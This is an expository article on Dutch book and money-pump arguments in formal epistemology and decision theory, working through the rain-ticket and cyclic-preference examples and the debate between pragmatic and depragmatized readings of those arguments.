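# Pragmatic and depragmatized readings of Dutch book and money-pump arguments

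## How a sure loss is constructed

Dutch book arguments concern what degrees of belief a rational agent may have, and money-pump arguments concern what preferences the agent may have. Dutch book arguments start from the fact that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will find acceptable a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In a money-pump argument, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of trades that returns them to the option they started with. Philosophers and decision theorists use the two kinds of argument to defend probability theory as a standard for belief and expected utility theory as a standard for choice, but they disagree about what role the losses play in that defense.

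The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey started the discussion in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability", where he remarked in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book (a bookmakers' term for a combination of bets) against anyone who broke the laws of probability. According to Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the Italian mathematician and philosopher Bruno de Finetti published the first proof of the result behind the remark. Nobody is sure why such a book is called "Dutch". In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek finds the phrase in a 1955 paper by Lehman, who took it from bookmakers, and regards the usual story about canny 17th-century Dutch merchants as speculation.

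### Credences and tickets

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). Someone who thinks a coin is fair has credence 0.5 that it will land heads. Writers connect credences to choices by imagining tickets. A ticket on a proposition pays a fixed prize, the stake, if the proposition is true, and nothing if it is false. An agent's betting quotient is the price at which she would buy or sell the ticket, divided by the stake. If she would trade a $1 ticket on heads at $0.50, or a $100 ticket at $50, her betting quotient for heads is 0.5.

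For simplicity, the standard set-up assumes that the agent has one price for each ticket and will buy or sell at that price, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to her however many she already has. It also assumes that her betting quotient for a proposition equals her credence in it, because a ticket that pays $1 with probability 0.6 pays $0.60 on average.

The rules that credences are supposed to obey are the three axioms of probability:

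1. Non-negativity: no proposition has a credence below 0.
2. Normalization: a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not rain", has credence 1.
3. Finite additivity: if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

Credences that obey the axioms are coherent. Coherent credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. For example, rain and no rain exclude each other, so by additivity the credence in "rain or no rain" is the sum of the credences in each, and by normalization that sum is 1.

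### The rain example

In an exercise from Schwarz, an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. Her credences add up to 1.2, so they are incoherent. A bookie offers her two tickets for $0.60 each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Each price matches her credence, so she finds each purchase acceptable and buys both.

| | If it rains | If it does not rain |
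|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Both tickets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

She has paid $1.20 for two tickets, exactly one of which will win and return $1, so she loses $0.20 whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money however the world turns out. At exactly $0.60 she is indifferent between buying a ticket and not buying it, but she would also lose money at a price she considers a bargain. If she bought the tickets at $0.59 each, she would still lose $0.18 on the pair.

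If her credences had added up to less than 1, the bookie would have bought tickets from her instead. With credence 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, she would have sold both tickets for $0.40 each, taken in $0.80 and then had to pay out $1.

The bookie and the agent could each work out the whole scheme from her prices, without a weather forecast. Hájek adds that the bookie need not be cunning or hostile, since a fool or a well-wisher might offer her the same tickets by accident, and she would lose the same $0.20. Inside knowledge would not help him build a Dutch book. A bookie who knew that it was going to rain could take money from an agent with coherent credences, but only because it was going to rain. The term "exploitable" excludes such cases, because an agent is exploitable if someone who knows no more about the world than she does could build a Dutch book or a money pump from her own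 attitudes.

### The theorem and its converse

The rain example is an instance of the Dutch book theorem: if a set of betting quotients violates the axioms of probability, then some set of bets at those quotients is certain to lose money. The proof shows, for each axiom, how to construct such bets when that axiom is violated.

An agent violates non-negativity if, for example, she has credence −0.1 in some proposition. She values a $1 ticket on it at minus ten cents, so she would pay someone ten cents to take the ticket. She has then lost ten cents, and if the proposition is true she owes a dollar as well. She violates normalization if her credence in a tautology is not 1. If it is 0.9, she will accept $0.90 for a ticket that must pay $1. If it is 1.1, she will buy the same ticket for $1.10.

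A bookie needs three bets to exploit credences that violate additivity. In Schwarz's example, A and B can't both be true, and the agent has credence 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B". She buys a ticket on A for $0.40 and a ticket on B for $0.20, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $0.50. If A or B is true, she collects $1 on one of the tickets she bought and pays $1 on the ticket she sold. If neither is true, no ticket pays out. The payoffs cancel in every case, so she loses the $0.10 difference between what she spent on tickets and what she received for the one she sold. In general, if her credences are p in A, q in B and r in "A or B", her loss is the difference between r and p + q. If r is larger than p + q, the bookie reverses every purchase and sale.

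The Dutch book theorem alone gives nobody a reason to be coherent, because it doesn't rule out that coherent agents are just as exposed to a sure loss. Hájek calls this a gaping loophole and illustrates it with mortality. Everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but that is no argument for the rule, because everyone who keeps it will die too.

In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse Dutch book theorem, which says that if a set of betting quotients obeys the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients is certain to lose. A coherent agent who goes by expected payoff accepts a bet only if its average payoff, weighted by her credences, is zero or more. The average payoff of a collection of bets is the sum of their individual averages, so any collection she accepts also has an average of zero or more. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have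 a negative average, so there must be at least one possible case in which she does not lose.

The probability axioms make an agent's credences behave as weights in an average. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains, another pays $1 if it doesn't, and the agent values each at her credence times $1. With credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, she pays $1 for the two tickets and gets $1 back. If both credences are 0.6, the weights sum to more than 1, so she pays $1.20 for the same certain dollar and the bookie keeps the $0.20 difference.

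The converse holds only if "bet" and "sure loss" are defined carefully, as Vineberg points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets. The second axiom must also match the kind of loss in question. If it covers only the tautologies of propositional logic, an agent can obey it and still lose for certain by betting against "if b has F, then something has F", which is a logical truth but not a propositional tautology. If the axiom covers all logical truths, she can still lose for certain by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over". Coherence at a single moment also does not protect an agent from every Dutch book, because some exploit violations of other rules, such as those for revising credences over time. These qualifications do not affect the rain example, which uses an elementary tautology.

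### A money pump

Preferences can lead to the same sort of loss without any uncertainty at all. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets his example in a dean's office in 1955, where three contracts lie on the desk:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B because A carries more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But the salary difference between A and C is large enough to outweigh the prestige, so he prefers C to A.

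The candidate starts with A. The dean offers him C in exchange for A and $20. He prefers C, so he pays. The dean then offers B in exchange for C and another $20, and he pays again. Finally, he pays a third $20 to trade B for A. He now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer. His preferences have not changed, so the dean can offer him C again and repeat the cycle.

This is a money pump: a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves him with something he could have kept, minus a payment. Each fee must be smaller than the margin by which he prefers the new contract to the old one. Gustafsson assumes that a strict preference always has such a margin, so the agent can't avoid the pump by preferring C to A but not by enough to pay anything for it. An agent who looks ahead can avoid this sequence, and exploiting him requires a more elaborate one.

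What the candidate's preferences violate is one of the axioms of expected utility theory. The theory deals with prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson works with four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y in the agent's eyes, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
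- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then she prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y in her eyes, and some other gamble between them is worse.

If an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, we can assign numbers (utilities) to outcomes so that she always prefers the prospect with the higher probability-weighted average. A proof of this is called a representation theorem. It shows that the agent can be described as maximizing expected utility, whatever goes on in her head. Preferences that obey the axioms are coherent in a sense parallel to that of credences. The candidate's cycle violates transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to regard A as at least as good as C. Gustafsson holds that there are compelling money-pump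 arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

### From a loss to a fault

None of this yet amounts to an argument that anyone is irrational. That the agent in the rain example can lose $0.20 for certain is arithmetic. That something is wrong with her is a claim of another kind, and it takes further premises to reach it. Hájek sets out a first version of the argument in four steps:

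1. The agent's credences match her betting quotients.
2. If betting quotients violate the axioms, there is a Dutch book at those quotients (the theorem).
3. If there is a Dutch book at her quotients, she is open to a loss, come what may, at the hands of a bookie.
4. If she is open to such a loss, she is irrational.

He adds the converse theorem as a premise that any proper statement of the argument needs. Of the premises, only the two theorems are mathematical. The step from separate bets to a combined loss also relies on the package principle, the assumption that bets acceptable one by one are acceptable together. Most defenders of the argument want to show that the agent's beliefs are at fault as beliefs, not just that she is irrational in some way.

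A person can be open to a sure loss without being irrational. Hájek's counterexample is someone who is less than certain that water is H₂O. On a common view in philosophy, water could not have been anything else, so a bet that it is not H₂O loses in every possible circumstance. But before the chemistry was known, such doubt was reasonable. A defender of the Dutch book argument therefore has to say which sure losses matter and what they are evidence of. Christensen, in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), reports that the move from guaranteed betting losses to constraints on rational belief has struck many philosophers as a non sequitur. Schwarz, who regards the Dutch book theorem as uncontroversial, writes in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* that he knows of no satisfactory statement of the argument built on it, and then attempts one.

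Money-pump arguments have the same gap, which Gustafsson fills with two principles. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. The second is that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, then the combination is irrational in every situation, including those where no one offers the agent a trade. An opponent can accept every step of the pump and still reject either principle.

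The readings of these arguments are different proposals about the missing premise. Applied to the rain example, they come out as follows:

- On the pragmatic reading, the trouble with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is that they expose the agent to the loss of $0.20.
- On the operationalist reading, which goes back to de Finetti, a credence is by definition a disposition to bet at a certain price, so coherence is a condition for measuring her beliefs at all.
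- On the inconsistent-valuation reading, which Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed from Ramsey, her fault is that she values one and the same thing in two ways: $1 as a certain dollar, $1.20 as a pair of tickets.
- On the belief-consistency reading, which Colin Howson and Peter Urbach share with Christensen, the two credences conflict with each other much as the full beliefs "it will rain" and "it will not rain" do, whatever the agent wants or prefers.

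The inconsistent-valuation and belief-consistency readings are both depragmatized in a wide sense, because on each the loss only displays a defect that the agent would have even if no one ever offered her a bet. Many authors use the word more narrowly. It comes from the title of Christensen's paper, and he meant it to exclude Ramsey and Skyrms, whose view he calls "pragmatic consistency" because it places the inconsistency in the agent's preferences. Hájek likewise uses "depragmatized" only for Christensen and for Howson and Urbach. Vineberg reserves it for arguments that presuppose no definite connection between credences and preferences. Skyrms and Armendt do presuppose one, so an objection to "depragmatized" arguments in the narrow sense may not affect their position.

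## The pragmatic reading, and the objection that there may be no bookie

On the pragmatic reading, what is wrong with the credences in the rain example is that they leave the agent open to losing $0.20. Vineberg sets out a standard version of the argument, which comes to this:

1. An agent finds a bet acceptable, whichever side of it she takes, if its price matches her credence.
2. If her credences are incoherent, some set of bets that she finds acceptable one by one is therefore certain to lose money. If her credences are coherent, no such set exists.
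3. It is irrational to be open to a certain loss that coherent credences would have ruled out.
4. So her credences ought to be coherent.

Apart from the package principle, the second premise is mathematical. The dispute is about how credences lead to bets and why being vulnerable to a loss should matter to someone who may never suffer it.

### From a credence to a bet

An agent loses nothing on an acceptable bet until she accepts it. Some writers therefore strengthen the first premise to say that she will take every bet at her price. This links incoherence more closely to an actual loss, but the stronger premise is false because people often turn down fairly priced bets.

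*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* generalizes the difficulty by arguing that any link between credences and bets strong enough to make the loss damning is too strong to be true. In its example, Joachim is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He will pay £50 for a ticket that pays £100 if she is both, and he will sell for £40 a ticket that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. These trades leave him £10 down, and he can't win it back, because whenever his ticket pays, he owes £100 on the ticket he sold.

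It would be plausible to call Joachim's credences irrational if nobody could have them without taking these bets. But credences have effects besides betting. A man who is confident that his partner loves him feels joy and makes plans for the two of them. We would still call him confident if he refused to bet on it, and no law of nature forces him to bet.

A credence more plausibly makes the matching bet very likely, but then the loss can be very unlikely. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which must be true. Her credences add up to slightly less than 1, and to profit from this a bookie has to buy a ticket from her on all 1,000. If each credence has an independent 99% chance of leading her to sell, the chance that she sells them all is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Even if she does, the fault may lie in how she acts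 on her credences. If a man ate nothing but mud and leaves for a week whenever he fell in love, his irrational diet would not make falling in love irrational.

The link could instead concern what Joachim ought to do. But if his credences are irrational, he ought to correct them and then choose by the corrected ones, which would not lead him into both bets. So if the argument succeeds, its first premise is false. The same problem arises if his credences are only supposed to permit the bets. A still weaker proposal is that each credence gives him some reason to bet, which other reasons can outweigh. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that his credences are irrational. The belief that a car is two years old is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and the belief that it has done 200,000 miles is a reason to sell it for £500. Anyone who acted on each belief separately would lose £4,500, yet there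 is nothing wrong with holding both.

A defender can avoid the charge of self-defeat by making the link between credences and bets conditional. If Joachim's credences were rational, it would be rational for him to take both bets. It isn't rational to take both, so his credences are not rational. This is a better argument, but it uses the loss as evidence of a fault in the credences, and it would work equally well if Joachim never lost any money. The pragmatic reading says the loss itself is the fault, so it needs someone to take his money.

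### No bookie, or a bookie who doesn't know enough

Usually no bookie is around to exploit an agent's incoherence. Schwarz's *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* quotes David Lewis's remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". Skyrms's *Coherence* lists Putnam, Kyburg, Glymour, and Chihara and Kennedy among those who objected that a cunning enough opponent may never turn up.

Hájek compares the argument to a warning against Venice. You can avoid any possibility of a painful death in Venice by never going there, but this is a reason to stay away only if such a death is likely enough to count against the pleasures of the trip. Similarly, the agent in the rain example has a practical reason to change her credences only if she thinks it likely enough that a bookie exists, wants her money and will take whichever side of each bet he needs. The probability axioms do not determine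 how likely she should think this is, and she may be right that there are no such bookies in her neighborhood. If she expects to meet one every thousand days and to lose $0.20 each time, her incoherence costs her a fiftieth of a cent a day.

A related objection is that a bookie who did turn up would not know the agent's credences. He doesn't have to, because he could sell her the two tickets by accident, as in the rain example. But this reply shows only that the loss is possible, and an accidental Dutch book is even less likely than a deliberate one. Kennedy and Chihara also pointed out that the bookie may need to know a very complicated logical truth to construct the bets. If he doesn't know it, he can't deliberately make a Dutch book against her.

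Ramsey's reply doesn't require a bookie. He held that all our lives we are in a sense betting. Someone who goes to the station, for example, bets that a train will run, and would stay at home if she were not confident enough of it. The agent in the rain example could lose money this way. Suppose she pays $0.60 to reserve an umbrella that is worth $1 to her if it rains, and $0.60 for a seat at an open-air concert that is worth $1 to her if it doesn't. Whatever the weather, she has spent $1.20 for $1 worth of benefit, though neither the umbrella shop nor the concert hall set out to exploit her.

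However, her loss depends on the prices. If the umbrella and the seat cost $0.30 each, she buys both and comes out $0.40 ahead. If they cost $0.70 each, she buys neither. Ramsey's remark shows that incoherent credences can lead to losses in ordinary life, but it gives no reason to think that people regularly face combinations of choices that add up to a certain loss. Nobody arranges the weather or the railway timetable to produce such a loss, as a bookie arranges his offers.

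The agent also has to weigh her expected losses against the effort of becoming coherent. Full coherence requires certainty about every tautology, including those too long for anyone to check. Vineberg thinks that for most people, trying to remove all such inconsistencies would be hopeless and counterproductive. She also doesn't think it is more rational to avoid incoherence by refusing to form an opinion when there is evidence to go on. Moreover, a sure loss can be small. Hájek points out that it is better to lose a penny for sure than to run a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars, and that a perfectly coherent agent can still make terrible bets. The balance might be different for a trader or an AI system that quotes prices to strangers all day.

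### Turning down the last ticket

Even if a bookie appears, the agent can refuse to bet with him, or buy the first ticket and refuse the second. After she has paid $0.60 for the ticket on rain, she holds a gamble that will leave her $0.40 up or $0.60 down. Her credences don't prevent her from adding up the payoffs, seeing that the second ticket would turn this gamble into a certain loss of $0.20, and refusing it.

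One reply is that she is still disposed to buy the second ticket, and that her foresight only masks the disposition, that is, keeps it from showing itself. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break when dropped. The reply may well be right about the agent, but it doesn't help the pragmatic reading. A fragile glass is a problem because it may break, and if the foam never comes off, the owner loses nothing. Anyone who still calls the masked disposition a defect must have something other than the loss in mind.

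Schwarz tries to make the argument work without an actual bookie or the agent's cooperation. For any agent with incoherent credences, we can imagine a counterpart who has the same credences but cares only about the money she will make on whichever trade she is currently offered. The counterpart always maximizes expected utility, so when a bookie offers her every bet in a Dutch book, she accepts them all and loses money that she could have kept. Schwarz reasons that her credences must be at fault, because her desires are strange but not irrational, and there is nothing wrong with the way she chooses. Whether credences are rational doesn't depend on what a person wants or which bets she will be offered, so the same credences must be irrational in the original agent too.

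Schwarz has some reservations about the step from the counterpart's loss to her irrationality. The counterpart doesn't care about her total wealth, and she got what she wanted on each trade. If she did care about the total, the loss would count against her, but she would also have a reason to turn down the last ticket. Moreover, the original agent never loses anything and need not expect to, so the counterpart's loss can only be a sign that something is wrong with the credences they share. A defender of the pragmatic reading who adopts Schwarz's argument has therefore moved to a depragmatized reading.

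### The Czech book

The bookie might also make the opposite trades. With credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the agent is as willing to sell a ticket at $0.60 as to buy one. If the bookie buys both tickets from her, she receives $1.20 and pays out $1, so she gains $0.20 whether or not it rains. Hájek calls such a set of bets a Czech book.

Swapping the two sides of a Dutch book turns it into a Czech book, a set of bets that guarantees the agent a gain. If agents bet only at prices that exactly match their credences, those with incoherent credences can therefore be offered a guaranteed gain, and those with coherent credences cannot. This gives an argument of the same form as the pragmatic one but with the opposite conclusion, that credences ought to be incoherent. If the pragmatic argument were good as it stands, it is hard to see why this one wouldn't be.

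Hájek's repair, which Vineberg reports, widens the set of bets the agent finds acceptable. A bet is fair if its average payoff, weighted by her credences, is zero, and favorable if that average is positive. Both arguments so far were limited to fair bets. But anyone who would buy a ticket at a fair price would also buy it for less, so favorable bets should be acceptable too. The table shows the difference this makes.

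| Agent's credences | Fair bets that together must lose | Fair bets that together must win | Fair or favorable bets that together must lose | Fair or favorable bets that together must win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | Exist | Exist | Exist | Exist |
| Coherent | None | None | None | Exist |

An incoherent agent still accepts the fair bets in her Dutch book and her Czech book, so nothing changes for her. A coherent agent is still safe from certain losses, because the proof of the converse theorem already covers favorable bets as well as fair ones.

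But if agents accept favorable bets as well as fair ones, a coherent agent can also make a certain gain. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and someone offers her the ticket on rain for $0.50 and the ticket on no rain for $0.30. She considers both prices favorable, so she buys both tickets for $0.80 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. The argument for incoherence needs the premise that coherence rules out certain gains, and this premise is now false. The argument for coherence keeps its premise, because only incoherent agents are open to certain losses from bets they consider fair or favorable.

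An incoherent agent can even miss a certain gain. If a bookie offers the agent in the rain example $0.55 for each of the two tickets, she could take in $1.10 and pay out $1. But she values each ticket at $0.60, so she refuses both offers.

The repair concerns which gains and losses are possible, and it doesn't show that the losses are more likely than the gains. In a town full of what Vineberg calls "Czech bookies", who always leave the incoherent agent on the winning side, she would do well to stay incoherent. A defender of the pragmatic argument therefore needs some claim about the people the agent bets with to connect incoherence with losing money.

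### Forced and competitive betting

In 1976, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter proposed starting from a forced betting situation, in which the agent must announce betting quotients and then bet at them, while an opponent decides how large each bet is and which side the agent takes. The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. They argued that incoherence is irrational in this situation, and then that the prohibition on incoherence extends to all other situations.

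Hájek describes a game of this kind, based on a proposal of de Finetti's, between an Agent and a Dutchman. The Agent first assigns a number to each of a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. The Dutchman sees her numbers and chooses a stake for each possibility. She buys the ticket on a possibility if its stake is positive and sells it if the stake is negative. Her score is the total payoff from the bets in whichever outcome is best for her, and the Dutchman's score is the negative of that amount. Her score is therefore negative only if she would lose money in every outcome.

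In the rain example, let p be her number for rain and q her number for no rain, and let the Dutchman choose stakes s and t. Her total payoff is

- s(1 − p) − tq if it rains, and
- t(1 − q) − sp if it doesn't.

If the Dutchman sets both stakes at $1, both expressions equal 1 − p − q. With p and q at 0.6, she loses the familiar $0.20, or $200 if the stakes are $1,000. If p and q add up to less than 1, he uses negative stakes instead. But if they add up to exactly 1, the payoffs become (1 − p)(s − t) and −p(s − t). When p is between 0 and 1, these can't both be negative, so no choice of stakes guarantees her a loss. At most, the Dutchman can ensure that she breaks even, for instance by setting both stakes at zero.

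The game is purely competitive, meaning that he wins whatever she loses. In a forced betting situation without this feature, incoherent quotients need not cost her anything. The opponent may not know enough logic to find the Dutch book, or he may choose the other side of every bet and give her a guaranteed gain. Skyrms imagines someone who faces only one opponent and knows that he will run any Dutch book in reverse. Such a person should announce incoherent quotients even if her credences are coherent.

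If both sides try to win as much as they can, the agent can gain from her incoherence only if her opponent makes a mistake. But competition alone does not require her to announce coherent betting quotients, because she could refuse to bet. Vineberg concludes that she should announce coherent quotients if she has to bet and her opponent plays optimally, since he could otherwise bankrupt her.

That is a conclusion about the quotients she announces, and she can announce coherent quotients without having coherent credences. The agent in the rain example could keep her credences of 0.6 and 0.6, announce 0.5 and 0.5, and avoid a sure loss. Kennedy and Chihara made this point against the argument from forced betting, as did Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz.

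Sometimes it even seems reasonable for an agent's betting quotient to differ from her confidence. Suppose she has to announce a quotient for a sentence that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. If she announces 0.5, an opponent who knows the answer is certain to take her money. He either pays her $0.50 for a ticket that must pay $1 or sells her a worthless ticket for $0.50. If she announces 1 or 0, she has an even chance of losing nothing. With a fixed stake of $1, her average loss is $0.50 either way, since a wrong guess costs her the whole dollar. But if her opponent can raise the stakes until she is bankrupt, she should guess, because an even chance of escape is better than none. Even then, a confidence of 0.5 still seems the reasonable response to her evidence, which hasn't changed.

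So Jackson and Pargetter's argument fails before they extend it to other situations, because even where the agent must bet against a skilled opponent, it doesn't follow that her beliefs should be coherent. The extension has its own problem. Skyrms asks whether a rational person must always act as if she faced a cunning bettor, even when there isn't one. He regards the study of how best to set prices for actual opponents as legitimate but very complicated. The best prices depend on who the opponents are and how they tend to bet, and may be far from the agent's real degrees of belief. He objects only to using the cunning bettor as a threat to make people obey the probability axioms.

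The pragmatic argument does support a narrower conclusion. If someone has to buy or sell at the prices she announces, whichever her opponent chooses, and he is out to win and able to work out the bets, she should announce coherent prices. The stakes must also represent what the bets are worth to her. They can't be so large that she worries about ruin, or so small that she feels what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Buying and selling must also be equally attractive. Darrell Rowbottom noted that they often aren't, because a seller gets the money at once, while a buyer pays now and may collect later. Under these conditions, the agent in the rain example should quote prices for the two tickets that add up to $1, at least if she cares about keeping her money.

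## Whether avoiding loss gives only a conditional reason to be coherent

If an agent should be coherent because she will otherwise lose money, that reason doesn't apply when she doesn't mind losing it. The terms for this objection come from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A hypothetical imperative, such as "if you want to catch the train, leave now", applies only to people who have the relevant end, while a categorical imperative applies to people whatever they want. Kant thought that moral requirements were categorical, and most people treat consistency similarly. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't can't excuse himself by saying he doesn't care about being consistent.

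Hypothetical imperatives belong to instrumental rationality, which is choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. On the pragmatic reading, the end is to avoid a sure loss and coherence is the means. The objection is that "be coherent" then means "be coherent if you mind the loss and expect to meet it". The shortage of bookies affects only what the agent should expect. Even an agent surrounded by bookies might not care what they take from her, but most defenders of the argument want its conclusion to apply to everyone who has credences.

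### Paying in whatever the agent values

The best reply is that the loss need not be in money. Suppose the agent in the rain example has no use for money but values every minute of her free time equally. A ticket that gives her an hour off if it rains is worth 36 minutes to her, and so is a ticket that gives her an hour off if it doesn't. She gives up 72 minutes for the pair and gets 60 back, so she loses 12 minutes whether or not it rains.

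Gustafsson builds this reply into his definitions in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He thinks money has no special relationship to rationality, and that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer to have more of it. He instead requires a "souring" of an option, a version that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The dean could have asked the candidate for an afternoon of committee work instead of $20. If the candidate minded losing the afternoon, Gustafsson's rule against giving something up for what one could have kept anyway would apply in the same way.

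Dutch book arguments use money in a similar way. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) describes a version due to de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the agent is a miser who desires only money and gets the same happiness from each extra dollar. This fictional miser's love of money stands in for the desire for happiness, which the argument's proponents take to be universal.

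If the reply works, everyone has a reason to be coherent except agents who want nothing at all. That makes the condition much easier to satisfy, but the reason is still conditional. Kant held that everyone wants to be happy, yet he classed advice about how to become happy as hypothetical, because its force depends on that want. If coherence is good advice for anyone with ends, that advice is hypothetical too.

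### What the reply takes for granted

The bookie also has to be able to take the good away. Someone might care only that a friend who died last year had a happy life. No trade can make that life better or worse, so a bookie can't take away anything she cares about.

Sometimes the obstacle is that nobody could offer the trade. Gustafsson discusses John Broome's example of a man who can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if the only alternative to staying at home is mountaineering, he would rather go, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences don't yet form a cycle, because staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. They form a cycle if he also prefers mountaineering to the first of these options,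 staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. But no one can offer him a choice between those two, because if mountaineering is available, Rome isn't the only alternative.

Gustafsson answers that the man may reasonably care about the cowardice, but not about the list of alternatives. If we describe the option as "staying at home without being a coward", the man can face a choice between it and mountaineering, and the pump works again. However, this answer depends on a view about what it is rational to care about, so it isn't available to someone who says only that the man should take the means to his ends, whatever they are.

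The agent's ends must also be comparable. Someone who cares only about things that come in whole units, such as coins, might prefer one option to another by less than a whole coin. The exploiter can then charge a small chance of losing a coin, which may earn him nothing but carries no risk for him. A harder case is someone who can't rank an apple against an orange and isn't indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a small bonus to either one would make her prefer it, but it doesn't. Gustafsson admits that in a simple pump she is permitted but not required to go along with the trades. She might stop halfway, and the exploiter would then have swapped an orange for an apple and made no profit. To show that her preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs premises beyond the fact that she has ends.

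A Dutch book requires a finer scale of value. The ticket on an hour off was worth exactly 36 minutes only because the agent valued every minute equally. Decision theorists usually avoid this assumption by expressing the stakes in utility. But the standard justification for assigning someone a utility scale is a representation theorem, which assumes that her preferences are already coherent. Rabinowicz (2014) notes a related difficulty in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*. If an agent's credences violate the axioms that expected utility theory assumes, we can't explain why she bets at those credences by saying that she maximizes expected utility. He sets the difficulty aside but concedes that it somewhat undermines these arguments.

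Rabinowicz finds another condition, which concerns how the agent makes decisions. An agent who is good at logic and arithmetic and prefers to be better off can be exploited only if she decides about each offer separately. If she treats the two rain tickets as a single purchase, she sees that she would be paying $1.20 for $1 and declines. He concludes that sure-loss arguments yield conditional recommendations, namely that people who want to decide issues one at a time had better be coherent. In his earlier *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008), he inferred that such arguments don't show that coherence is rational in itself.

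This condition is harder to escape than an interest in money, especially for decisions spread over time. It is easy to consider two tickets on a counter together, but few people can make this year's and next year's choices together and then stick to them. Rabinowicz therefore thinks the arguments are more compelling when the offers come at different times. The philosopher Isaac Levi, by contrast, held that only arguments about simultaneous offers are valid, and at first he regarded those as categorically valid.

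### Whether the means-end rule is itself conditional

Suppose now that the agent has ends that can be traded and compared, but she says she doesn't care whether she takes the means to them. If the rule "take the means to your ends" applied only to people who wanted to be instrumentally rational, she would be exempt. The reply therefore needs at least one requirement that doesn't depend on what she wants. Jean Hampton argued in *The Authority of Reason* (1998) that instrumental reason always rests on such a norm. On her view, people who find categorical imperatives mysterious can't avoid the mystery by accepting only hypothetical ones.

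If Hampton is right, the pragmatic reading has no advantage in doing without unconditional norms. It could still be useful to derive coherence from a norm that almost everyone accepts, such as the norm against knowingly giving something up for nothing. But philosophers disagree about what the norm of instrumental rationality demands over a series of choices. Johanna Thoma, whose argument Gustafsson discusses, distinguishes two versions:

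- At each moment, bring about the prospect you now most prefer among those still open.
- Do well by your preferences over the prospects that were open at the start.

She argues that a common form of the money-pump argument needs both standards. Its defenders use the first to predict that the agent will take each trade and the second to condemn the outcome. Gustafsson replies that we can accept both, because they never conflict for an agent whose preferences obey expected utility theory. If other preferences force an agent to break one of the two, that is the irrationality the argument is meant to expose. But someone who thinks that instrumental rationality consists only in serving one's present preferences would not accept the second standard.

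Even if the argument succeeds, the agent might have no reason to change. Broome distinguishes what rationality requires from what people have reason to do. In his view, rationality requires that if you intend an end and believe a means is necessary to it, you intend the means. You can satisfy this requirement by giving up the end, just as the agent in the rain example could satisfy "if you want to keep your money, be coherent" by no longer wanting to keep it. Broome believes that the requirements of rationality give people reasons, but says he can't prove it. Niko Kolodny argued in "Why Be Rational?" (2005) that they don't.

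If Kolodny is right, a sure-loss argument could show that credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are irrational without showing that the agent has any reason to revise them. The possible loss of $0.20 would give her a reason only if she minded losing the money and was likely enough to lose it. So the hypothetical-imperative charge is harder to answer when the argument concludes that she has a reason to be coherent than when it concludes only that incoherence is irrational.

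### A loss that only has to be possible

Gustafsson's argument has the more modest conclusion. It relies on his principle that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would make an agent act irrationally in one possible situation. The principle is based on the idea that there is no rational luck. Philosophers who deny moral luck say that of two equally reckless drivers, the one who happens to hit a child is no worse a person than the one who gets home safely. Similarly, Gustafsson thinks the candidate's rationality can't depend on whether he happens to meet a corrupt dean.

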